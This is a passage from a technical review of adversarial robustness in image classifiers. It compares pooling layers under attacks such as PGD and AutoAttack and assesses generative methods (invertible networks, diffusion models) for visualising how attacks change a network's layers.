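so smaller gradients should make a network harder to attack. Before training, the weights of a unit with $n$ inputs typically have a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which keeps signals equally strong from layer to layer. The fixed weights in average pooling are smaller, at $1/n$. According to a theorem in the paper, each average over $n$ values therefore shrinks the gradient by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Pooling squares of 2 by 2 halves it, and three such layers reduce it to an eighth.

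The experiments compared average pooling, max pooling and strided layers on CIFAR10, with 20 networks of each type. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same for all three types, but the networks with average pooling were the most robust. Their advantage was smaller than the theorem predicts because training made their gradients about ten times larger than at the start. This account does not use information loss, but it agrees with Zheng and colleagues' prediction that average pooling is the most robust.

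If the measure is right, the vulnerabilities of convolutional layers 2 and 4 should fall once they use average pooling. Zheng and colleagues do not report the layers' vulnerabilities for the new network. In the adversarially trained classifier, these two layers together account for only 2.4 points of error, while average pooling gained 2.2 points under the same attack. To explain that gain through these two layers alone, average pooling would have to remove nearly all their vulnerability. It seems more likely that retraining changed the other layers too.

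A stronger test would modify one layer at a time, retrain the classifier several times for each change, and check whether modifying more vulnerable layers brings larger gains. Convolutional layer 3 would serve as a control because, by this measure, there is almost nothing to gain there. The first layer would be the most interesting to test because it has the highest vulnerability in both classifiers.

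### Later evidence on pooling

In most later tests, average pooling is more robust than max pooling, but the size of the advantage depends on the network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, compared the two in the last pooling layer of a ResNet-18, which reduces each feature map to a single number. They used adversarial training on CIFAR10 and attacked with 20 steps of PGD. They also changed the strides of earlier layers to vary the size of the feature maps reaching the pooling layer.

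| Size of the last feature maps | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 49.05% | 47.30% |
| 4 × 4 (standard network) | 53.50% | 53.29% |
| 8 × 8 | 55.37% | 52.87% |
| 16 × 16 | 54.96% | 50.17% |

The difference is only 0.2 points in the standard network but 4.8 with the largest feature maps. Xu and colleagues explain the trend by treating the changes to a feature map's values as random. If these changes are independent and zero on average, more of them cancel when the average covers more values, while the largest change tends to grow. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves a similar result for Gaussian noise, whose variance falls by a factor of four when four values are averaged.

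Averaging helps only to the extent that the changes cancel. Random changes tend to cancel, but an attacker will try to prevent this. If an attacker raises all four values in a square by 0.1, the average and the maximum both rise by 0.1. Since the attacker controls the pixels and not the feature maps, some cancellation probably remains. This may be why the measured advantage of averaging is real but usually small.

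Max pooling also does well against some alternatives. In *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling* (2022), replacing it with convolutions lowered accuracy under attack in two of three CIFAR10 networks. The third was about as accurate but needed more than twice as many parameters. That comparison did not include average pooling and used only FGSM. *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), which also used FGSM, found that the choice of pooling affects how often attacks on transformers succeed.

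Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) show in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that results under FGSM alone can be badly misleading when a network has also trained on FGSM. They attribute part of the vulnerability of downsampling layers to aliasing, which occurs when a layer keeps too few values to represent a fine pattern, so that it looks like a coarse one. For example, if a layer keeps every second value of 1, 0, 1, 0, the result is 1, 1, the same as for a uniformly bright area. Their pooling method computes the frequencies in a feature map and keeps only the lower half in each direction, before aliasing can occur.

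They trained a ResNet-18 variant on CIFAR10 with FGSM and then tested it with AutoAttack, a much stronger combination of attacks. Both attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Downsampling | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.37% | 0.00% |
| Standard, with training stopped early | 61.71% | 3.76% |
| Blurring before downsampling | 78.36% | 0.06% |
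| Wavelet pooling | 64.16% | 5.92% |
| FrequencyLowCut pooling | 58.25% | 36.69% |

These results are a problem for the information-loss hypothesis. FrequencyLowCut pooling keeps a quarter of the numbers, as max pooling does, and throws away all fine detail, yet it was by far the most robust. The kind of information a layer discards seems to matter more than the amount. Blurring, which resembles average pooling, gave almost no protection here. However, the experiment mainly tests whether a network can learn general robustness from a one-step attack, so the ranking might be different with PGD training. Without adversarial training, FrequencyLowCut pooling made little difference. Under PGD with a limit of 1/255, accuracy rose from 7.15% to 10.00%.

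*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks on each image, including one that uses random search instead of gradients, and counts the image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Of 49 defended classifiers tested, all but one had lower accuracy under AutoAttack than their original papers had reported. AutoAttack can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Two MNIST classifiers had reported accuracies under attack of 97.35% and 95.60%, but under AutoAttack the first fell to 90.85% and the second to about 92.8%.

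Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues used AutoAttack when they compared average with max pooling. Most of the differences they found are small enough that a stronger attack could erase or reverse them, though it could also enlarge them. When Xu and colleagues enlarged the feature maps of a network with ordinary PGD-based adversarial training, the gain was 0.4 points under 20-step PGD and 1.1 points under AutoAttack. On MNIST, increasing PGD from 40 to 100 steps lowered accuracy by 7.4 points for the max-pooling classifier and 4.1 points for the average-pooling classifier, so the shorter attack had missed many errors in both.

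Broader searches for robust architectures have emphasised other choices. *RobArch* (2023) tested changes to a ResNet-50 one component at a time, including the width of its first stage and where it first downsamples. *Robust Principles* (2023) recommends a range of depth and width, convolutions in the first stage, and a design for the repeated blocks that includes smooth activation functions. Its principles do not cover the choice between average and max pooling.

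## Other generators: invertible networks and diffusion models

The pooling experiments compare layers that discard information in different ways, but they do not show what each layer discards. InterpretGAN cannot show this either, because it generates only one of the many images that share nearly the same latent representation $l$. It fills in any details that $l$ does not determine, such as whether a person wears glasses.

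The information a layer discards, also called its invariances, is whatever differs between inputs that the layer maps to the same latent representation $l$. Some generators can sample many images from one $l$. If such a generator works well, the images share the features the layer kept and differ in those it discarded.

### Separating what a layer keeps from what it discards

In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) use two networks alongside the classifier. The first is an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an image into a code $u$ of 128 numbers and a decoder turns the code back into an image. It learns from images alone, without the classifier, so the code should describe the whole image, including what the classifier's layers discard. All layers share one autoencoder.

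The second is a conditional invertible network $t$, which needs separate training for each layer. Given $l$, it converts the code into 128 other numbers, $v$, and it can also convert them back:

$$v = t(u \mid l), \qquad u = t^{-1}(v \mid l)$$

To make this possible, each block of the network splits its input into two halves, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and changes one half at a time:

$$\tilde{u}_1 = u_1 \cdot s_1(u_2, h) + m_1(u_2, h), \qquad \tilde{u}_2 = u_2 \cdot s_2(\tilde{u}_1, h) + m_2(\tilde{u}_1, h)$$

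The scales $s$ and shifts $m$ come from small ordinary networks, and $h$ is a resized version of $l$. Given $\tilde{u}_1$, $\tilde{u}_2$ and $h$, we can compute $s_2$ and $m_2$, solve the second equation for $u_2$, and then solve the first for $u_1$. Rombach and colleagues stack 20 such blocks and shuffle the numbers between one block and the next.

Training pushes $v$ towards a standard normal distribution, the same one for every $l$. The loss comes from the change-of-variables formula, by which the probability density of the code equals the density of $v$ times the factor by which $t$ stretches the space around $u$. Taking the negative logarithm gives

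$$-\log p(u \mid l) = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|t(u \mid l)\|^2}_{\text{keep } v \text{ small}} \; - \; \underbrace{\log\left|\det \frac{\partial t(u \mid l)}{\partial u}\right|}_{\text{do not shrink the space}} + \text{constant}$$

The network could minimise the first term by mapping every code to zero, but the second term penalises this shrinking. The average loss is lowest when $v$ is standard normal whatever $l$ is. Then $v$ is independent of $l$ and contains only information the layer has discarded. To generate several images for one $l$, one picks random values of $v$, computes $t^{-1}(v \mid l)$ for each and decodes the results.

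Rombach and colleagues tried this on FaceNet, a face-recognition network, drawing 250 images for each of 100 photographs at several layers. The images varied more at deeper layers, mainly in pose, which a network for recognising people should ignore. But glasses stayed in place at every layer, so FaceNet apparently treats them as part of a person's identity. The same procedure would help interpret InterpretGAN's images in which the woman's hat turns into hair. If nearly every image drawn from a layer showed a hat, that layer would still encode the hat.

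They also tested the method on a case where the result was predictable. They gave MNIST digits random colours and trained a classifier to name the digit, a task that doesn't require colour. As expected, between 4,000 and 36,000 training steps, the share of variation in background colour explained by the layer they examined fell from 38.4% to 2.8%, while the share for digit class rose from 2.6% to 36.1%.

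### Decoding an attacked photograph

For an adversarial example, Rombach and colleagues combine the discarded information of the clean photograph with the latent representation of the attacked one:

1. Compute $v = t(\mathrm{Enc}(x) \mid f_{pre}(x))$ from the clean photograph, where $\mathrm{Enc}$ is the encoder.
2. Run the attacked photograph through the classifier to get $l^* = f_{pre}(x+\delta)$.
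3. Decode $t^{-1}(v \mid l^*)$ into an image.

Without an attack, the first and third steps cancel out, so the result for every layer is the autoencoder's copy of the photograph. This is an advantage over InterpretGAN, whose separately trained generators each change the clean photograph differently.

A made-up example with a single number shows how the combination works. Let $u$ be the brightness of a woman's hair, 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that, among photographs with the same $l$, brightness has mean $\mu(l)$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The ideal network computes $v = (u - \mu(l))/\sigma$, the number of standard deviations by which the hair is brighter than that mean. After the attack, the decoded brightness is $\mu(l^*) + \sigma v$.

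| What the layer encodes | $\mu(l)$ | $\mu(l^*)$ | $\sigma$ | $v$ | Brightness after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair brightness, which the attack changes | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.32 |
| Neither hair nor gender | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1.6 | 0.82 |
| Only gender, which the attack changes | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.1 | 0.62 |

In the second case the hair stays the same, because all information about it comes from the clean photograph. In the third case the layer contains no information about hair beyond what gender implies, but the hair still darkens, because men in this imaginary collection have darker hair on average. Like InterpretGAN, the method can therefore turn a correlation in the training photographs into a visible change. But it limits this effect, because a woman with unusually bright hair becomes a man with unusually bright hair rather than a typical man.

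The main demonstration uses a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. An FGSM attack changes the network's label for a photograph from "Siamese cat" to "mountain lion", though the photograph looks almost the same to a person. Images decoded from successively deeper layers change gradually from the cat towards the mountain lion. This agrees with what Zheng and colleagues found for digits and faces using a different generator and attack.

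Four further examples show an African wild dog labelled as a dhole, a snow leopard as a leopard, a West Highland white terrier as a Yorkshire terrier, and a Blenheim spaniel as a Japanese spaniel. In all five examples the wrong label is a close relative of the right one, so they do not show what the images would look like if an attack produced an unrelated label. Rombach and colleagues judged the images by eye and did not feed them back into the ResNet-101 to check whether it gave them the same wrong labels. Also, $t$ learned only from clean photographs, so its output for an unusual $l^*$ is partly guesswork.

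Another network in the same paper could help settle whether attacks on faces alter beards before hair. This network is also invertible and rearranges the autoencoder's code into separate groups of numbers for hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age and smiling. Comparing these groups before and after an attack, layer by layer, would show which changes first. Rombach and colleagues used the network to edit faces, not to study attacks. Editing the beard group did not change women's faces, which they attribute to the network having learned that beards depend on gender. A beard would therefore probably appear on the attacked woman only once the gender group had changed too.

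### Discarded information and vulnerability

Rombach and colleagues also measure how much a layer discards. They compare how much the code varies when only $v$ changes with how much it varies when both $v$ and the photograph change:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{v}\; t^{-1}(v \mid f_{pre}(x'))}{\mathrm{Var}_{v,\,x}\; t^{-1}(v \mid f_{pre}(x))}\right]$$

The result is near 0 if $l$ determines the whole picture and 1 if $l$ contains no information about it. The imaginary layer that encodes only gender discards 80% of the variation in hair brightness, because the variance within each gender is $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and the total variance, with equal numbers of women and men, is 0.05.

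Rombach and colleagues report that an attack's ability to change the decoded image is "strongly correlated" with this share across the layers of the ResNet-101, and they conclude that growing invariances cause vulnerability. They give no correlation coefficient. Both quantities rise with depth, and any two quantities that do so will be correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

It is also unclear why discarding information should make a layer easier to attack. An adversarial perturbation succeeds because the layers respond to a change they should ignore, but a layer that discards a feature does not respond when that feature changes. A simpler explanation is that a deep layer keeps little besides the class, so any large shift in what it keeps looks like a change of class. This would explain why the attack is more visible in images from deep layers without implying that those layers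 cause the vulnerability.

The measure could still help test the information-loss hypothesis of Zheng and colleagues on their MNIST classifiers. If the hypothesis is right, the discarded share should rise most at convolutional layers 1, 2 and 4 and the first fully connected layer. The measure could also be used to compare networks with max and average pooling and check whether average pooling really preserves more information.

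### One image or many: the effect on realism

Rombach and colleagues compared their model's images with those of a decoder that returns one image per representation, built and trained following Dosovitskiy and Brox. Both models were trained on photographs of animals, mostly carnivores, and both took representations from layers of AlexNet as input. They scored the images by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the distribution of features in generated images with that in real ones. Lower values mean more realistic images.

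| AlexNet layer | FID, many images | FID, one image |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 23.6 | 25.2 |
| First fully connected layer | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Second fully connected layer | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Class scores | 26.4 | 36.1 |
| Class probabilities | 27.4 | 352.6 |

The two methods perform similarly at layers that keep most of the picture, but differ greatly at the class probabilities, which are nearly the same for all photographs that the classifier confidently gives the same label. A decoder without random input therefore produces nearly the same picture for every wolf, while the invertible network can vary the pose and background.

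The FID measures only realism. A generator that produced realistic animals at random, regardless of $l$, would get a good score, so the table does not show that the images are faithful to the layer.

### Diffusion models conditioned on a representation

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise. During training, one mixes a photograph $x$ with random noise $\epsilon$ in varying proportions:

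$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\,\epsilon$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the photograph disappears in the noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise from the mixture. To generate a picture, one starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise in each of many steps.

Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent (2021), in *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About*, also give the network the latent representation of the photograph, so that training minimises

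$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\epsilon,\,t}\,\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\, t,\, l)\right\|^2$$

Since $l$ helps the network predict the image under the noise, the network learns to use it. Different starting noise then produces different pictures for the same $l$. Bordes and colleagues call this a representation-conditioned diffusion model (RCDM) and train a new one for each representation they study. Most of these representations consist of the 2,048 numbers that a ResNet-50 produces by averaging each of its last feature maps over all positions.

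Their main subject is self-supervised learning, which trains a network without labels. In most of the methods they study, the network learns to give similar representations to altered versions of one picture, such as different crops or colourings. The self-supervised networks still kept colour information, although this training might be expected to remove it. When Bordes and colleagues converted a photograph to grey before computing $l$, the images generated from these networks were grey too. Colour information was missing only from the output of a small additional network that comes later, which researchers use during training and then usually remove. A network trained with labels discarded more of the background and the object's style than the self-supervised networks did.

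### The dog that becomes a lion

Bordes and colleagues then attacked a photograph of a dog with FGSM, aiming for the label "lion". Self-supervised networks don't predict labels, so they had added a final layer, trained with labels, to each one. For the network trained with labels throughout, the generated images showed a lion even when the perturbation was too small to see. For two self-supervised methods, SimCLR and SwAV, the images showed dogs until the perturbation became visible. Bordes and colleagues conclude that self-supervised networks are more robust to small perturbations.

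The labels changed much as the pictures did. Under weak attacks, the self-supervised networks kept the same label or switched to another breed of dog. The comparison is therefore between an attack that succeeded and attacks that mostly failed. Testing whether the two kinds of network represent a successful attack differently would require a stronger method, such as PGD, that makes them all output "lion". FGSM takes only one step, so its failure is also weak evidence of robustness.

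A second difficulty is that the generator followed the supervised network less closely than it followed the others. Bordes and colleagues tested this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They generated new images from each photograph's representation, computed the representations of those images, and ranked the validation photographs by how close their own representations were. A rank of 1 means the original photograph was the closest.

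| Network | Mean rank of the original |
|---|---|
| DINO (self-supervised) | 1.00 |
| Barlow Twins (self-supervised) | 1.00 |
| SwAV (self-supervised) | 1.01 |
| SimCLR (self-supervised) | 1.16 |
| Trained with labels | 5.65 |

Bordes and colleagues attribute the last figure to the network rather than the generator. Training with labels pulls all photographs of a class together, so a small error can put another photograph closer than the original. This is plausible, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class and the photographs ranked ahead of the original may well show the same kind of animal.

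A later test measured distances instead of ranks, and the generator did worse. Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model*, ran an RCDM on a ResNet-50 trained with labels, using 200 photographs. The average squared distance from the target representation was 277.2 for the generated image and 70.7 for the nearest other photograph in the collection, so a different photograph would usually have matched the layer better than the generated image did.

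The generator may make additional errors on an attacked representation because the representation differs from anything in its training. Bordes and colleagues saw such errors with segmentation masks, which are images of street scenes that show each kind of object, such as a road or a car, in one flat colour. A generator trained on ImageNet drew these masks poorly, but one trained on such masks redrew them almost perfectly from the same network's representations. This means $l$ contained the information, and the first generator had failed to use it. Something similar could happen with attacked photographs, although they are much closer to ordinary photographs than the masks are.

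The lion is probably not just an artifact of the generator, since the attack aimed for that label and the classifier gives it to the attacked photograph. The contrast with the dogs is less certain, because the generators differed in quality and the attacks did not succeed equally well.

The procedure of Bordes and colleagues also differs from that of Rombach and colleagues, although Bordes and colleagues describe the two as the same. An RCDM starts from random noise and does not carry over the discarded information of the clean photograph. A change in the background between the clean and the attacked image may therefore be due only to different noise. One has to compare several images from each representation and look for differences that persist.

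### Keeping the layout of the feature maps

Averaging over all positions removes the layout of the picture. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) instead uses the last feature maps before this averaging, which in a ResNet-50 are 2,048 grids of 7 by 7 numbers. It starts from an existing text-to-image diffusion model, leaves its weights unchanged, and trains a copy of some of its parts. The copy receives the feature maps and adds its output to that of the original. The text prompt is the same for every picture and specifies only a detailed, high-quality image.

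For each of three classifiers, they reconstructed 10,000 photographs and checked how often the classifier gave the reconstruction the same top label as the original. They repeated this with the averaged features.

| Classifier | Same top label, feature maps | Same top label, averaged features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% | 22% |
| ConvNeXt | 76% | 18% |
| SwinV2 | 81% | 23% |

Neukirch and colleagues take the low figures on the right as a sign that averaged features are too coarse for studying a network. That cannot explain the figures for the label, because a ResNet-50 computes its label from the averaged features alone. The generator must have failed to use information that the features contained. The figures do not apply directly to the RCDM, which receives the averaged features in a different way, but they show how easily a generator's weakness can be mistaken for a loss of information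 in the layer.

Agreement on the label is a weak test of whether an image is faithful to a layer. When Neukirch and colleagues gave the diffusion model only a text prompt naming the class, the ResNet-50 labelled 68% of the resulting images as that class, compared with 63% of the images generated from feature maps. The images from feature maps clearly contain more than the class, though, since they match the original's composition much better.

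SwinV2 gave the original label to 65% of the images made from ResNet-50 features, and ConvNeXt to 60%, about as often as the ResNet-50 itself. The images therefore seem to show their class in a way that different networks recognise, rather than through a pattern that affects only one of them.

Neukirch and colleagues developed a procedure that would also suit adversarial examples, although they used it for another purpose and did not study such examples. To see what one part of a feature map represents, they weaken that part and generate one image from the original map and one from the altered map, starting both from the same noise. They do this with five different noise samples and take the median difference at each pixel. The same calculation could compare the feature maps of a clean and an attacked photograph, and it would filter out many of the differences due to chance.

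Neukirch and colleagues trained generators only for the last layer with a spatial layout, so these generators cannot show where in the network an error caused by an attack begins. They also point out that one needs a way to detect feature maps unlike those in the training data. An attack could produce such maps.

### Matching the features without training

Shirahama and colleagues avoid training altogether. They take an existing diffusion model and steer it towards the target representation while it generates a picture. At each step, they estimate the finished image $\hat{x}_t$ from the noisy one, run it through the classifier and compute how far its representation is from $l$. They then adjust the predicted noise to reduce this distance:

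$$\epsilon' = \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t) + w\,\nabla_{z_t}\left\|f_{pre}(\hat{x}_t) - l\right\|^2$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy picture in this diffusion model's compressed form, and $w$ sets the strength of the correction. Because the early steps determine the layout, Shirahama and colleagues repeat each of the first five steps 1,000 times and each later step eight times. Generating one picture for a ResNet-50 takes about two and a half hours on a consumer graphics card.

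The resulting images match the target far better than those of the RCDM, with an average squared distance of 8.6 instead of 277.2, but they are often less realistic. Three graduate students rated each image and most often judged that it had major flaws but recognisable main objects. For the ResNet-50, they could recognise none of the main objects in 17.1% of the images.

The close match should be interpreted with some caution because the method directly minimises the same distance used to measure its success. It also follows the classifier's gradient, as FGSM and PGD do, and may lower the distance partly by adding patterns that affect the classifier but look meaningless to a person. Shirahama and colleagues interpret some of the flawed images as evidence about the network. When a picture of a wolf with broken anatomy nearly matches a real wolf's representation, they suggest that anatomy may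 have little effect on the representation, but the steering could equally have caused the flaw.

Their experiments use ordinary photographs and captions, not adversarial examples. Given an attacked photograph, the method might draw an object from the wrongly predicted class, or it might draw the original scene with a faint disturbance that reproduces the effect of the attack, as inversion by pixel optimisation can. The second outcome is less likely with a diffusion model because it tends to produce natural pictures, but the steering counteracts this tendency.

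### Simpler decoders and invertible classifiers

In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025), the decoder again returns a single image. It learns to reconstruct the input image from the last layer of a vision transformer by minimising the squared pixel error. Allakhverdov and colleagues use it to compare encoders, the networks that supply image features to larger systems. Reconstructions were better from the encoder SigLIP2, whose training includes describing images and filling in hidden parts, than from its predecessor SigLIP, which learned only to match images with texts.

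Allakhverdov and colleagues judged each reconstruction by its similarity to the original photograph, as measured by two standard encoders. This shows how much of the picture survives, which is useful for comparing encoders but less suitable for studying attacks, whose effects such reconstructions tend to hide. They did not try adversarial examples, and they warn that the decoder may produce implausible pictures from features that are rare in its training data.

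Using an existing GAN takes much less computing power. Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, connect the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 to StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can generate images of all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They generate 5,000 images for each class they study, record the layer's output for each image and fit a linear regression from this output to the GAN's internal code. Only the regression needs training.

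The method does not yet work well on real photographs or with vision transformers. Wehrheim and colleagues used it to study how a classifier's decision changes between similar classes, such as pugs and chihuahuas, not to study attacks. One could still use it to study attacks on a generated picture, since the picture's GAN code is known and would serve as a reference. When Wehrheim and colleagues gradually moved the layer's output from one class towards another, the pictures just before and just after the change of label looked almost the same. In an attack experiment, a clean and an attacked input may therefore produce matching images even if the classifier labels them differently.

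Researchers have also built invertible classifiers, which need no separate generator because one can compute the input exactly from a layer's output. But for an attacked photograph, exact inversion only returns that photograph. The network's inversions could explain an attack only if it separated what determines the label from everything else. An invertible network is also a different classifier from the one whose errors need explaining, as are the adversarially trained networks of Engstrom and colleagues.

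### Choosing a generator

The method of Rombach and colleagues is the most suitable alternative to InterpretGAN for finding the layer at which an attack begins to change the picture. It works at any depth, needs only one autoencoder for all layers and holds the discarded information constant. Its images are only 128 by 128 pixels, and someone would still have to test how well they match the layer.

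FeatInv is a reasonable choice for the last layers of a modern classifier, provided that the reconstructions of the clean and attacked images start from the same noise. The guided method of Shirahama and colleagues is practical only for a few images, but it can be used to check a trained generator. If both methods produce a lion from the same attacked representation, the lion is less likely to be an artifact of either one.

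| Method | Layers covered | Images per representation | Training | How its developers measured fidelity | Used on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpretGAN | All blocks and fully connected layers | One | One GAN per layer; 528,000 iterations each for faces | Accuracy on explanation images of attacked digits, without a clean baseline | Yes, PGD |
| Rombach and colleagues | Any; shown from early layers to the output | Many | One autoencoder, plus an invertible network per layer | Realism only (FID) | Yes, FGSM |
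| Bordes and colleagues | Averaged last feature maps and the additional training network | Many | A full diffusion model per representation | Rank of the original photograph | Yes, FGSM |
| Neukirch and colleagues | Last feature maps | Many | 45 to 60 hours on two graphics processors per classifier | Agreement on the label; similarity of features | No |
| Shirahama and colleagues | Final feature vector | Many | None, but about 2.5 hours per image | Distance between representations | No |
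| Allakhverdov and colleagues | Last layer of vision transformers | One | One decoder per encoder, on 115,000 photographs | Similarity to the photograph according to two encoders | No |
| Wehrheim and colleagues | Second-to-last layer | One | A linear regression | Distance from the original generated picture | No |

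## Testing whether an image reflects the classifier or the generator

When the explanation image for the attacked picture of a woman shows a beard, the attack may have changed something in the layer, or the generator may have added the beard because of what it learned about men. Explanation images can mislead in several ways, and no single test detects them all.

| Problem | What a viewer might see | Test |
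|---|---|---|
| The attacked representation is unlike those in the generator's training | Broken faces, or convincing ones that have little to do with the layer | Distance to clean representations; round-trip test on attacked inputs |
| The layer changed in a way that no natural image would produce | A natural-looking change with a different cause | Comparison of the change in the layer with the change in the images |
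| The generator uses only the predicted class | Similar faces for different photographs with the same label | Swap test |
| The generator cannot draw rare objects | Hats missing from both the clean and the attacked row | Count of objects; search for an input that produces one |
| The layer keeps a feature that the image lacks | A hat that disappears at some layer | Linear probe |
| The image contains a pattern that only the classifier responds to | A face that looks female but gets the label "male" | Independent classifier |

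### Attacked inputs and the round-trip test

An attack may produce a representation unlike any that InterpretGAN's generators received in training. A researcher can check this by measuring how far a representation lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set, both for the attacked image and for a sample of clean photographs that the generator did not train on. If the distance for the attacked image is larger than for 99% of the clean photographs, the generator is probably extrapolating.

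A plain distance can miss a shift along a direction in which clean photographs hardly vary, so it is better to first divide the shift along each direction by the standard deviation of clean photographs in that direction. For InterpretGAN, one should also measure the distance after the compression network, because the rest of the generator receives only that network's output.

The round-trip test feeds the explanation image back into the classifier and compares the new latent representation with the one it came from:

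$$e(l) = \frac{\|f_{pre}(G(l)) - l\|}{\bar{d}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance between the representations of two clean photographs. An error of 0 means a perfect match, and an error of 100% means that a random photograph would match about as well. InterpretGAN's objective does not require a match, so the error may be large even on clean photographs. The important question is whether the error is larger on attacked photographs, which an average over both kinds would hide. The ranks that Bordes and colleagues report for their diffusion model come from clean photographs, so they do not show how well the model handles attacked ones.

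Bordes and colleagues also compared the distance between a generated image and its target with the target's distance from random photographs, photographs of the same class, the nearest training photographs and altered copies of the original. In their examples for two self-supervised networks, the generated images were closer to their targets than any training photograph was.

For an attack, the most useful reference is how far the attack itself moved the layer. If it moved $l$ by 20% of $\bar{d}$ and the generator has an error of 48%, as one of Dosovitskiy and Brox's did, the error is larger than the effect. But the errors for the clean and the attacked image may be similar and partly cancel, so one should also compare the two changes directly:

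$$\Delta = l^* - l, \qquad \hat{\Delta} = f_{pre}(G(l^*)) - f_{pre}(G(l))$$

The attack changes the layer's representation by $\Delta$, producing $l^*$, and the two explanation images reproduce a change of $\hat{\Delta}$. If the cosine between $\Delta$ and $\hat{\Delta}$ is near 1, the difference between the images reflects the attack's effect on the layer, but if it is near 0, the visible difference has little to do with that effect.

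A low cosine can also indicate a change that has no natural counterpart. For example, a layer might have two units. The first measures beards, from 0 for none to 1 for a full beard, and the second stays near 0 on every clean photograph. An attack moves a woman's representation from (0, 0) to (0.3, 0.9). The generator can only draw natural-looking faces, so it might draw light stubble, which the classifier maps back to (0.3, 0), giving a cosine of 0.32. The stubble reflects a real but small part of the change, and the wrong label may depend entirely on the second unit.

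Neukirch and colleagues gave their generator weighted averages of two photographs' feature maps, and it became less faithful on these unusual inputs. The generated image's own feature map was usually least similar to the target average when the two photographs were weighted equally. Weakening a single concept worked better than strengthening one. They suspect that strengthening produced larger values than any in the generator's training.

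### Recovering images from disturbed features

Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, measured how much one can disturb a representation before the picture is lost. They added Gaussian noise to the layers of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier, and reconstructed 64 photographs from the noisy values. They measured the disturbance as the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between the original and the noisy values. To reach a distance $c$, the noise needs a variance of about

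$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(l)\left(\frac{1}{(1-c)^2} - 1\right)$$

At $c = 0.7$ the noise has ten times the variance of the representation, but the pictures recovered from the lower layers still stayed within a correlation distance of 0.1 of the originals.

Onoo and colleagues avoided GANs and diffusion models because these could introduce biases from their training data. They instead used a deep image prior, a network not pretrained on photographs. For each picture, they adjusted the network until its output produced nearly the target values in the classifier's layer. The network's structure still favours smooth, coherent pictures. To check how much this contributed, they left out the classifier and added the noise directly to the pixels. The table gives the largest amount of noise from which they could still recover the picture.

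| Where they added the noise | Largest disturbance with recovery |
|---|---|
| Pixels, without the classifier | 0.32 |
| First layer of block 1 | 0.81 |
| First layer of block 2 | 0.78 |
| First layer of block 3 | 0.73 |
| First layer of block 4 | 0.40 |
| First layer of block 5 | 0.11 |

The prior alone cannot explain the results for the first three blocks. Onoo and colleagues attribute them mainly to redundancy. VGG19's first layer turns an image's 150,528 values into about 3.2 million, and images can produce only a small part of all possible outputs of that size. Most random noise falls outside this part, so the reconstruction removes most of it. In block 4, the margin over the prior is small and varies widely between photographs.

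A normal-looking picture from an early layer therefore does not prove that the layer is undisturbed. These results also do not show that reconstructions would remove an attack's effect, since Onoo and colleagues did not test adversarial examples. An attacked photograph is itself an image, so its representation is one that images can produce, and a reconstruction is less likely to drop the change.

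In the same experiments, the reconstructions for CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, were unstable and often came out as a single colour. The optimisation had failed, but a viewer might conclude that the layers contained almost nothing.

### The swap test

A generator that uses only the class will draw a convincing woman for every photograph labelled female, so the label of each image will match that of its photograph. The swap test detects this by keeping the class fixed. It uses 100 photographs that the classifier labels female with the same confidence, and the generator makes an explanation image from each. A separate network then ranks all 100 photographs by their similarity to each image. If the generator uses the layer's representation of each photograph, the original should rank near the top. If it uses only the class, the average rank will be about 50. With a diffusion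 model, one can also keep the starting noise fixed, swap the representations of two women, and check whether the generated images swap too.

A narrower version of the test is more useful for the beard. It counts how many clean photographs of beardless men produce explanation images with a beard. If many do, a beard in the attacked woman's explanation image indicates little more than "male".

A generator can fail the swap test because the layer has discarded everything except the class, in which case no generator could recover the person. InterpretGAN's objective also allows a generator to exchange faces within a class, so a generator could fail even if it uses the whole layer.

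Reconstructing pictures from brain scans poses a similar problem, because it also combines a limited signal with a powerful generator. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct imagined pictures, describes how the reconstructions drift towards a typical picture of the inferred class as the signal weakens. They stay realistic, and common measures may not detect the drift. A typical picture of a dog scores well on high-level similarity to a photograph of another dog, and it is enough to identify that photograph among pictures of cars and houses. The swap test must therefore stay within one class.

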